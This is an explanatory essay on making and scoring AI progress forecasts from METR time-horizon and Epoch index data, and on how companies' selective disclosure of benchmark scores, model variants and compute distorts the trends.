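# Keeping AI trend forecasts honest when the underlying data is selectively disclosed

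## How AI trend forecasts are made and scored

Forecasts of AI progress estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability, such as finishing a month-long software project or doing the work of an AI researcher. Forecasters usually begin with trend extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it into the future. Many of those measurements come from the companies that build the systems, and the companies do not publish everything. Selective disclosure, which means choosing which results to publish based on what they show, can distort the fitted curve and the forecast based on it.

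Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, keeps its own version of a public capability index, with internal benchmarks added. According to the essay *Over eight months of progress in two*, scores rose by 15.7 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When Claude Mythos Preview from April is added, the rate from February onward becomes 67.4 points a year, or 28.8 if the new trend line starts at the earlier Opus 4.5. A forecaster without the Mythos Preview score would have extended the slower trend in good faith.

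### The steps of a trend forecast

The forecaster must first choose a measure with room left to rise. Most single benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) soon run out of room. David Rein, a researcher at the AI testing nonprofit METR, explains in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that models do very poorly on a new benchmark, improve, and then saturate it, so a trend over many years needs a scale that outlasts any one test.

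The forecaster next gathers scores, usually one per model, dates each by the model's public release, and keeps only the record-setters. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, explains in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) that its default dataset includes a model only if it scored strictly higher than every earlier release. This filter is sensible because a new small, cheap model is little evidence about the frontier. However, it makes the trend line sensitive to which models companies withhold. Withholding a mediocre model has no effect, but withholding a record-holder removes the top point, and a later public model may then take the record months after another system had passed that score.

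The forecaster then fits a line to the data. If a measure grows exponentially, the forecaster takes its logarithm first, because the logarithm of a quantity that doubles at a steady pace rises in a straight line. Finally, the forecaster extends the line to a future date.

The choice of curve matters a great deal at that last step. Epoch AI compared eight, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. To mimic real forecasting, it fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the later data, then added one observation and repeated the process. On three of four capability measures, the best performer was a pair of separate straight lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for other models, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could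 not determine a growth rate. On the fourth measure, a set of machine-learning coding problems that allows five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line performed best and there was no acceleration.

A combined trend also depends on which companies it includes. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic's about ten times. The frontier companies' combined revenue (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised 8 times in early 2026, as Anthropic became a larger share of the total. Someone who saw only the total would conclude that the whole industry had sped up.

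### Time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. The easiest tasks take seconds, such as Rein's example of picking out which of a few files probably holds a password. Writing a short script to process a small data file takes a few minutes to half an hour. A task at the top end, repairing a neural network whose internal word representations someone has scrambled, takes machine-learning engineers about eight hours.

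METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times; for the rest it relies on estimates. It runs each AI agent six times on each task. It then fits a logistic curve, which has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·ln t))

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, and a and b are numbers fitted for that model. The 50% horizon is the t at which p equals one half, which works out to e^(a/b).

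A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take humans, not how long the AI works. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nearly all the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with success criteria that a computer can check.

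METR (2026) re-estimated the trend in January with a larger set of 228 tasks. The growth factors in the last column are calculated from the doubling times.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | about 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days (interval 107 to 161) | about 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 17 times |

Part of the recent fast growth in time horizons comes from the new task set. The post-2023 doubling time was 165 days with the old tasks, and the new ones lowered the estimates for 2023's GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5. But the slope seems fairly stable when the task set is held constant. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons of individual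 models were much less certain, since a systematic error as large as the spread between different people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

Equal steps on the scale may not be equal steps in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. METR is running out of long tasks and calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

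The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, so it doesn't depend on one set of tasks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* describes a joint statistical fit that infers each benchmark's difficulty from the results of the models tested on it and gives more weight to the informative benchmarks. The same fit lets Epoch AI score models that have not been tested on every benchmark. The units are arbitrary, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon.

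Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best ECI score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The two models that fix the scale came out in June 2024 and August 2025, which implies a pace of roughly 18 points a year. At 5 points per doubling of the time horizon, the horizon would double about every three and a half months, which is close to METR's own figure for the same period. Anthropic's in-house version, the AECI, uses the same method but adds the company's internal benchmarks and models.

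Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability, including these two, has a true interval scale. On such a scale, each extra unit always represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same change in temperature. If that is right, and it is hard to see what would refute it, "progress has doubled" is always a statement about a particular index. Forecasts can still be useful if they name the index and the level on it.

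### From a doubling time to a date

If the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every D months, then after t months it is H₀ × 2^(t/D). Turned around, the wait until some target H is

t = D × log₂(H / H₀)

METR's January time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was 320 minutes. A target of one working month, about 170 hours, is about 32 times longer, or five doublings. Counting from the model's release, a doubling time of 7 months puts the target 35 months away, in October 2028, while a doubling time of 4 months puts it 20 months away, in July 2027. Changing only the doubling time therefore moves the forecast by 15 months.

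Uncertainty about the starting point affects a forecast less than uncertainty about the doubling time. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, about one doubling either way, which shifts the forecast date by roughly 4 to 8 months however distant the target is. An error in the doubling time shifts the date further with each doubling needed to reach the target.

It also causes errors when a trend is extrapolated backwards. In September 2025, Rein started from a two-hour horizon, followed the 7-month trend back to the middle of 2023, and got 15 minutes. METR's January 2026 estimates for the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4 were 3.5 and 3.6 minutes. Rein was calculating aloud in an interview, so the error is understandable, but a trend line that is off by a factor of four for past models deserves little trust as a forecast.

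Forecasters have to use judgment to choose a doubling time, because a fitted trend line doesn't show what caused the trend. The essay *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent rate at one doubling per 3.5 months, or about tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold on the old 7-month trend. Its author nonetheless expected the slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027. The author argued that companies had made quick gains by scaling up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) from a small base, and could not keep multiplying it once it took a large share of their computing budget.

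### Probabilities, calibration and the Brier score

A forecast that gives only a date is hard to score, because almost every date turns out wrong by some amount. Forecasters therefore state probabilities, such as a 70% chance that some public model reaches a 170-hour horizon by July 2027. Resolution is the step when the deadline comes and someone settles the question, using a rule and a source agreed in advance.

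Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Events given a 70% probability should happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts. A forecaster can be well calibrated but useless by giving the long-run average as the answer to every question.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, rewards calibration and informativeness together. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

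Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower is better. Always answering 50% earns 0.25. For a single forecast of 70%:

- the event happens: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09
- the event does not happen: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

Without the squaring, the Brier score would reward forecasters for exaggerating their confidence. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believed 70% would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) but only 0.30 for claiming 100%. Under the Brier score, the average penalty is 0.21 for the honest 70% and 0.30 for the false 100%. In general, someone who believes q and reports p expects a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster's report doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper. Fithian used a set of proper rules to compare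 ways of estimating time horizons. The property matters for AI forecasts because audiences tend to reward confident predictions, and a score that did the same would encourage forecasters to hide the doubt that readers most need to see.

This also makes it possible to separate a wrong forecast from an overconfident one. Suppose seven of ten events happen. A forecaster who gave each event a 70% chance was on the wrong side three times but was perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.21. A forecaster who gave each event a 95% chance was on the wrong side the same three times but was overconfident, and scores 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% throughout.

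Ranges work the same way, so a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile should contain the truth six times in ten. The essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a forecaster who now works at METR, revisits an early 2026 prediction of the longest time horizon at the end of that year. The median was 24 hours and the 20th-to-80th percentile range was 15 to 40 hours. Within weeks METR had measured about 12 hours. The range is more informative than a median that proves too low. Starting from the roughly five hours of Opus 4.5, the range corresponds to doubling times between about four and a half and eight and a half months, while METR's fit to models since 2024 already gave doubling times of 109 days on the old tasks and 89 on the new. The forecast therefore gave less than a one-in-five chance that the recent pace would continue. That looks overconfident, although a single case cannot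 prove it.

### Who relies on these forecasts

METR's chart of time horizons has spread most widely. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a synthesis of research on AI's capabilities and risks, and says experts use it to forecast capabilities and estimate economic effects. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has called it the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AIs, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a critical article that also admits to citing the graph regularly.

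Companies also use trends in their safety commitments. Whether Anthropic has reached its early-warning threshold for the risks of automating AI research depends partly on how fast its models are improving. The company judged the risk from its July 2026 models to be low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The same day, METR published an estimate, based on confidential data, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. AP (2026) reported the estimate to a general audience amid calls for a slowdown in AI development.

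The largest decision now under discussion is whether the leading companies should use such curves to pace themselves. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that they adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. No company would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's own loss curve and remarking that labs rarely share this kind of data.

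## Where capability data goes missing

Results can go missing at several points between a company's own testing and a forecaster's chart. The harm to a forecast depends mostly on whether the resulting bias changes over time. If every published score is 5 points too high, the trend line starts too high but its slope is still correct. Inflation that grows each year also makes the slope wrong, which does more harm to distant forecasts.

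### Benchmarks picked for the announcement

Companies choose which test results to include in a release announcement, and their choices vary widely. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, catalogued the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in 139 model releases in 2025. Of these, 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. Even the most popular, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. Developers also increasingly cite tests they built themselves. There were 36 such benchmarks, over half of them published in 2025, and OpenAI highlighted ten of its own.

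This is evidence of selection, but not direct evidence of hidden bad results. The dataset covers announcements rather than the longer technical documents that often accompany them, and it can't include scores that nobody published. Some omissions also have an innocent explanation. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported score on MMLU (a broad multiple-choice knowledge test) or MATH-500, probably because the strongest models had nearly maxed out both. The paper adds that a developer may also leave out a test because of cost or marketing. Dropping a saturated test loses little information about frontier models, though it makes weaker models harder to compare with them.

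The scores that companies publish seem fairly accurate. Epoch AI compared developers' own results on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, with its own runs. xAI reported 87.5% for Grok 4, and Epoch AI measured 87%. Google reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Epoch AI measured 84.8%. Mistral's figure for one of its models was lower than Epoch AI's. Gaps of this size are within sampling error. The comparison covers only one benchmark and one model per company, but it suggests that the problem is which scores companies choose to publish, rather than errors in those scores.

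The choice can matter for a combined index such as the ECI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the fit behind it:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The original fit covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but used only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, so about four-fifths were missing. If a company leaves out the tests on which its model does worse than its general capability would predict, the fit overestimates C.

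Ho and colleagues tested for optimised or selectively reported scores and found no statistically significant evidence of them. That is mildly reassuring, although the test could easily miss a modest bias because the grid is so sparse. The index also has some protection because part of its data comes from Epoch AI's own runs, and model developers don't choose which of those results to publish.

Overall, this kind of selection raises published capability scores. It steepens the trend only if companies are becoming more selective, and they may be, since a growing share of benchmarks are made in-house.

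### Many variants, one published score

A company can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. The best-documented case involves Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a score for each AI model, adjusted for the strength of its opponents.

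In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited the Chatbot Arena leaderboard using data on 2 million battles, or head-to-head model comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unannounced entries, they collected a random sample of battles from January to March 2025 and traced the anonymous models to their makers. Meta had 27 private variants running in the weeks before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on the separate leaderboard for image tasks. Google had 10 during the sampling period, and no academic laboratory had any. Companies did not have to publish the scores of the variants they dropped.

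Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even when nobody cheats. Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so the top one probably reflects both merit and luck. Singh and colleagues simulated this with variants whose average true score was 1200. They report the gain inconsistently, as roughly 100 points from 10 variants in one part of the paper and roughly 50 points from 20 variants in another. The gain depends on how widely the variants are assumed to differ.

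Their experiment on the live leaderboard is more informative. They submitted two identical copies of their own Aya-Vision-8B model without telling the operator. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models landed between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which had looked like good candidates for release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. The first gap can only be luck, and each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. The second gap combines luck with a real difference in how much voters liked the two versions.

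LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the spread in the simulation was arbitrary and bore no relation to its data. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new users vote. It also denied favouring large companies, saying that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed, under a policy public since March 2024. It had helped Cohere, where several of the paper's authors work, to test nine unreleased models that year.

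LMArena is right that fresh votes remove the effect of luck. However, they don't remove the advantage of a variant that voters really prefer but that is no better at anything else. Llama 4 is an example. Willison (2025), a software developer's blog, reproduces LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its ranked model was a version customised to appeal to human voters. More votes would have measured that version more precisely, but they would not have measured how good the publicly released model was.

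Arena's policy page *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, still allows companies to test several unreleased variants under anonymous labels. Arena sends the results privately to the company and takes the variant down. If the company later releases the model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A company can withdraw an unreleased variant during testing, but it can't stop the test of a public model.

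This also pushes scores up, and it would steepen a trend if companies tested more variants each year. Outsiders don't know whether they do, because there is no public count of variants by year.

### Models that stay inside the company

Holding back a record-setting model has the opposite effect, since the public frontier then lags the real one.

OpenAI's o3 is a mild case, because the public knew it existed before its release. Epoch AI's table of models lists its publication date as 20 December 2024, but the version in the table came out on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. At section one's pace of roughly 18 ECI points a year, that delay is worth about 6 points. The same table lists AI co-mathematician, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics research, as "Unreleased", with a date in May 2026 and no ECI score. Claude Mythos Preview could change Anthropic's trend so much only because Anthropic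 chose to publish a score for a model that it was not offering to the general public.

Outside organizations hold some of the missing measurements. Arena, for example, has vote data on unreleased models but gives the scores only to the companies that made the models.

Release lag is the delay between a model's existence and its public score. A constant lag shifts every point on the trend later by the same amount without changing the slope. A lengthening lag flattens the trend, and a shortening lag makes progress appear to accelerate. In every case, a forecaster who wants to know what companies have, rather than what customers can buy, will estimate too low.

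### Training compute and test settings

Some forecasters extrapolate the inputs to AI instead of the scores. The most important input is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The training compute column in Epoch AI's table is blank for GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4 through 4.7, and Gemini Pro 2.5 through 3.1. The figures it does include have confidence labels.

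| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | Confidence label | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 126.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 148.2 |

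The two speculative entries matter most for the frontier. Most of the firmer recent figures are for models with downloadable weights, many of them Chinese, which used perhaps a tenth of GPT-5's compute or less. Someone who plotted only the figures labelled "Likely" or "Confident" might conclude that frontier training runs had shrunk since GPT-4.

Filling the blanks by guesswork, such as inferring compute from capability, is also risky. Better models have usually used more compute, but if the estimates are roughly right, Grok 4 used over seven times as much as GPT-5 and has a lower ECI.

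The effect on forecasts depends on how the forecaster uses the numbers. Underestimating compute makes algorithms look better than they are, since the same capability seems to have come from less hardware. A forecaster who expects hardware spending to slow while algorithms keep improving would then be too optimistic. But someone who assumes that compute kept growing at an earlier, faster pace makes the reverse mistake. The ECI avoids the issue because Ho and colleagues deliberately built it to assume nothing about compute.

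Public evaluation records often omit test conditions too. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a study of these records, found no maximum output length in 95.6% of them and no temperature (which controls how random the model's answers are) in 93.9%. No record of an AI agent test stated the evaluation plan or limits. Agents often score higher when given more time and more attempts, so part of the rise in scores between two releases may come from more generous limits, and outsiders can't tell how much without knowing the settings.

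### Participants who opt out

Some gaps arise outside companies. METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI tools and others without. AI made them 19% slower, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. To see whether this had changed, METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. Developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one.

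Randomising which tasks allow AI makes the two groups of tasks comparable, but it can't account for tasks that developers never submitted. By late 2025 many developers disliked working without AI so much that they refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants told METR that they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk doing them by hand. The tasks they withheld are the ones on which AI helps most. One participant described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

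Suppose a developer has ten tasks of ten hours each, and AI halves the time on four of them and does nothing for the other six. The true saving is 20 hours in 100, or 20%. If the developer keeps two of those four tasks out of the study, the measured saving is 10 hours in 80, or 12.5%.

In METR's raw results, returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks these figures are probably lower bounds on the true effect for its developers, and only very weak evidence of the size of the improvement. METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have contributed to the likely underestimate. After tasks were assigned, one developer completed none of those on which METR had forbidden AI, and people who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long any one task took.

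This kind of missing data is a problem for trend forecasts because it gets worse as AI improves. As the tools become more useful, more of their best uses drop out of the sample, so a series of such trials would show slower improvement than actually occurred.

METR has considered paying more for shorter, more intensive experiments, or assigning fixed tasks so that developers can't choose them. It has also considered assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, which would fix the selection of tasks but worsen the selection of people. In May, METR (2026) tried a survey instead. It calls the survey a useful complement but a flawed one, because people find it hard to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately.

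### Why companies might want to look weaker

Companies have reasons to promote some results and play down others. High scores help them attract customers and investors, but governments may restrict a model that looks dangerous, and rivals can learn from a detailed account of how a company reached a result. A company can therefore gain by publishing a strong coding score while saying little about the model's hacking skill and nothing about how it was trained.

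A developer's caution may sometimes lower a model's capability itself, not just its published score. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's time-horizon estimates for 2025 relied heavily on 14 tasks that take humans between one and four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a measured horizon of 59 minutes, succeeded on around 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long but on none of the six longer ones, which were mostly cybersecurity contests. The essay's author suspects that Anthropic had avoided training on such material for safety reasons.

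That is a guess, but with so few tasks, one or two extra successes noticeably lengthen the measured horizon. METR had also published the task topics, so a company that happened to train on similar problems would get a longer measured horizon without trying to. A METR researcher who worked on the original study replied that the small number and narrow range of tasks was among the top reasons people over-interpret time horizons.

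Results on public and private tests can differ considerably. *How far behind are open models?* compared the best downloadable models with the best closed ones on 17 benchmarks. The downloadable models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. The paper suggests that developers of downloadable models may be failing to filter test questions out of their training data, or tuning their models to the tests. A trend fitted to one set of companies therefore can't simply stand in for another set whose data is missing, though this discrepancy isn't itself selective disclosure, since all the scores are available.

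### What silence reveals

If companies choose what to publish, readers can try to learn from what they leave out. Economists have a classic argument, called unravelling, that a company's silence should reveal almost everything it withholds. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981.

Suppose five companies have each run the same test and scored 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. Each knows only its own score, which it can publish for free but can't fake. If all five stay quiet, a buyer assumes the average, 70, for each of them. That guess is too low for the companies with 80 and 90, so they publish. The buyer now knows that a quiet company has 50, 60 or 70, and assumes 60. The company with 70 therefore publishes, the buyer's guess falls to 55, and the company with 60 publishes as well. Only the company with 50 has nothing to gain by publishing, so the buyer can infer its score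 even though it stays quiet.

Forecasters often can't assume that a missing score is a bad one, because that inference depends on several conditions that AI companies often don't meet. If it held, forecasters could fill the gaps accordingly, and selective disclosure would hardly matter.

The inference that a quiet company has the worst result depends on disclosure being free. Suppose five companies have results of 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50, and buyers assume that any quiet company has the average result of the quiet group. If publishing reduces each company's payoff by 12 points, the company with 90 still publishes, because a net 78 beats the average of 70. The average for the rest is 65, so the company with 80 publishes for a net 68. The average then falls to 60, and the company with 70 stays quiet because publishing would net it only 58. Three companies are now quiet, so a buyer can't infer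 that any particular one has the worst result. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) explains why managers disclose selectively by distinguishing information that affects a firm's future earnings once it is released from information that doesn't.

Companies lose almost nothing by publishing a released model's score on a well-known public benchmark. Publishing an internal model's score can put a company at a large disadvantage, because rivals can learn from it how fast the company is moving. Security is another reason to withhold results, since a full account of a test on biological weapons could help someone misuse the model. However, companies differ in what they disclose. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the published reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and each report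 included useful details that the others lacked. If one company could safely publish a detail, the others probably could have too.

**The audience must be able to check.** Outsiders can check results for public models reasonably well, as Epoch AI's reruns of GPQA Diamond show. For internal models and internal benchmarks, they have only the company's word. Outsiders also check less often than they could. *Evaluation Cards* looked at 49,865 model-benchmark pairs and found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of them.

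**The audience must know that the data exists.** Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would cost their firms nothing to release. Dye's answer was that outsiders can't be sure the managers have any. In the example above, suppose that publishing is free and that each company has a 50% chance of never having run the test. A quiet company may now be hiding a poor score or may have no score, and untested companies would score 70 on average. The buyer's best guess for a quiet company is then about 66, so companies that scored 50 or 60 do better by staying quiet. If the chance of having no data is only 10%, the guess falls to about 57 and only the company that scored 50 stays quiet.

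A missing score is most revealing when everyone knows the company must have run the test. GPQA Diamond is cheap to run and very popular, so a major company that released a model without a score on it would invite suspicion. A missing score reveals less for the 38.5% of benchmarks that Baack and colleagues found in only one release each, because nobody expects other companies to have used them. Private variants make the problem worse, because a leaderboard reader can't tell whether a company with one public entry has no hidden entries or 26.

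**The audience must want one thing.** The finance professors Philip Bond and Yao Zeng add this condition in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018). In their model, a firm dislikes risk and doesn't know whether its audience will like a high result or a low one. Publishing an extreme result is a gamble, because one audience would reward it heavily and another would punish it. Staying quiet is safer, so firms with results at either extreme stay silent and firms with middling results publish. Bond and Zeng cite some evidence from business schools, where top schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely.

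Bond and Zeng's model fits AI companies better than the simple story does, because a very high score on a test of hacking or autonomous research might please investors and alarm regulators. If their model applies, the missing data includes results for the most capable AI models, which determine the frontier trend. Mythos Preview is a counterexample, since Anthropic published a striking result for it. Anthropic also restricted access, which may have let the company look strong to investors and careful to regulators.

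**The audience must be suspicious enough.** Even where the other conditions hold, unravelling relies on readers drawing the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), using a laboratory game in which one player decides whether to reveal private information to another. The informed players behaved as the theory predicts, revealing good news and withholding bad. They also judged correctly, on average, how the others would react. Many of the receiving players were not sceptical enough about withheld information, so withholding it benefited the informed players.

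The receivers made this mistake when they did not get repeated feedback. Forecasters of AI progress are mostly in that position, since a company that withholds a score seldom publishes it later. The experiment was a simple game without professional forecasters, who may be warier, but it suggests that readers of a release announcement will tend to treat a missing score on a standard test as average. That is probably too generous when the company has released the model, the test is cheap to run and popular, and top models do not yet score near its maximum. For an unreleased model, a missing score is little evidence of weakness and may even be a sign of strength.

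## Statistical models for missing and selected data

Some established statistical methods for missing data can estimate how much withheld scores, private variants and late releases distort a trend. Each depends on an assumption about why the data are missing.

### Why the reason for a gap matters

The standard classification of missing data goes back to the statistician Donald Rubin, who asked in *Inference and Missing Data* (1976) when an analyst can safely ignore the process that removed the data. In his theory, every data point has some probability of being missing (*Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*), and the classification depends on what determines that probability.

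Data are missing completely at random if every case has the same probability of being missing. For example, if a disk failure destroyed a random tenth of Epoch AI's test runs, the surviving runs would be a fair sample of the whole. The analyst would lose some precision, but the trend line wouldn't be biased.

Data are called "missing at random", a confusing name, if the probability that a value is missing depends only on things the analyst can observe. Suppose Epoch AI skips a costly test more often for expensive models, based only on their price. Expensive models tend to be better, so a plain average of the tested models would be too low. Among models with the same price, the tested ones are on average no better or worse than the untested ones, so the analyst can use price to estimate the missing scores.

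Data are missing not at random if the probability that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after the analyst has accounted for the observed data. Selective disclosure almost always creates this kind of gap, for example when a company runs a test, dislikes the result and leaves it out of the announcement.

Rubin showed that an analyst using likelihood or Bayesian methods can ignore the process behind the gaps if the data are missing at random and the parameters that govern the gaps are "distinct" from the ones the analyst wants to know. The second condition would fail if, for example, the pace of AI progress determined how much companies publish, because the number of gaps would then carry information about the pace.

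The published data alone can't show whether the gaps are harmless. Suppose a company runs ten tests and publishes six scores that average 0.7. Those six scores look the same whether the other four average 0.7 or 0.3. The economist Charles Manski thinks researchers assume far too readily that gaps are harmless. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), he argues that the "missing at random" assumption is rarely credible for data that researchers merely observe. Perhaps the only setting where scientists agree on it is an ideal randomised experiment, in which everyone complies and nobody drops out.

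### How the ECI fills its gaps

Epoch AI's index deals with missing scores through item response theory, a method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. The formula combines a model's ability C (its ECI score) with a benchmark's difficulty D and slope α, also called discrimination. Epoch AI's *Methodology* writes it out in full:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

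When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI illustrates the slope with WeirdML, a set of machine-learning coding problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
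| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A model that scores 59% on WeirdML probably has an ability of about 150, and the formula predicts that it would score 72% on ARC-AGI, even if nobody has run that test. Epoch AI reports each ability as an average with a 90% interval. The fit uses only the scores that exist, and does not account for release dates, companies or the reasons a score is missing.

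Under Rubin's conditions, a forecaster can ignore why scores are missing as long as the omissions add no information beyond what the reported scores already show. Skipping a saturated test meets this condition because the model's other results predict its score, but skipping a test on which the model did unexpectedly badly does not.

Suppose two benchmarks both have difficulty 145 and slope 0.1, and a model scores 70% on one and 54% on the other. The 70% alone implies an ability of 153.5 and the 54% alone implies 146.6, so the two together give an estimate of about 150. If the company publishes only the 70%, the estimate is 3.5 points too high. At the recent pace of roughly 18 points a year, that equals about ten weeks of progress.

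Epoch AI also includes a model in the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9. This rule keeps out models that the benchmarks can't measure well, but it lets a company keep a model off the index by publishing very few scores. The rule could also exclude a model that is too strong for nearly all the existing tests, which is the kind of model a forecaster most wants to include.

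To test for selective reporting, Ho and colleagues compared nine benchmarks that at least one of eight large developers had reported with ten that none had. All were created in 2024 or later. On the paper's scale, models looked 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks. Frontier models gained about 0.55 units a year, so the gap equals two to three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps of similar size (p-values from 0.1 to 0.37), so Ho and colleagues did not consider the gap statistically significant. Still, it is in the direction that selective reporting would produce. Training models towards popular tests would produce the same gap, and the comparison can't separate the two.

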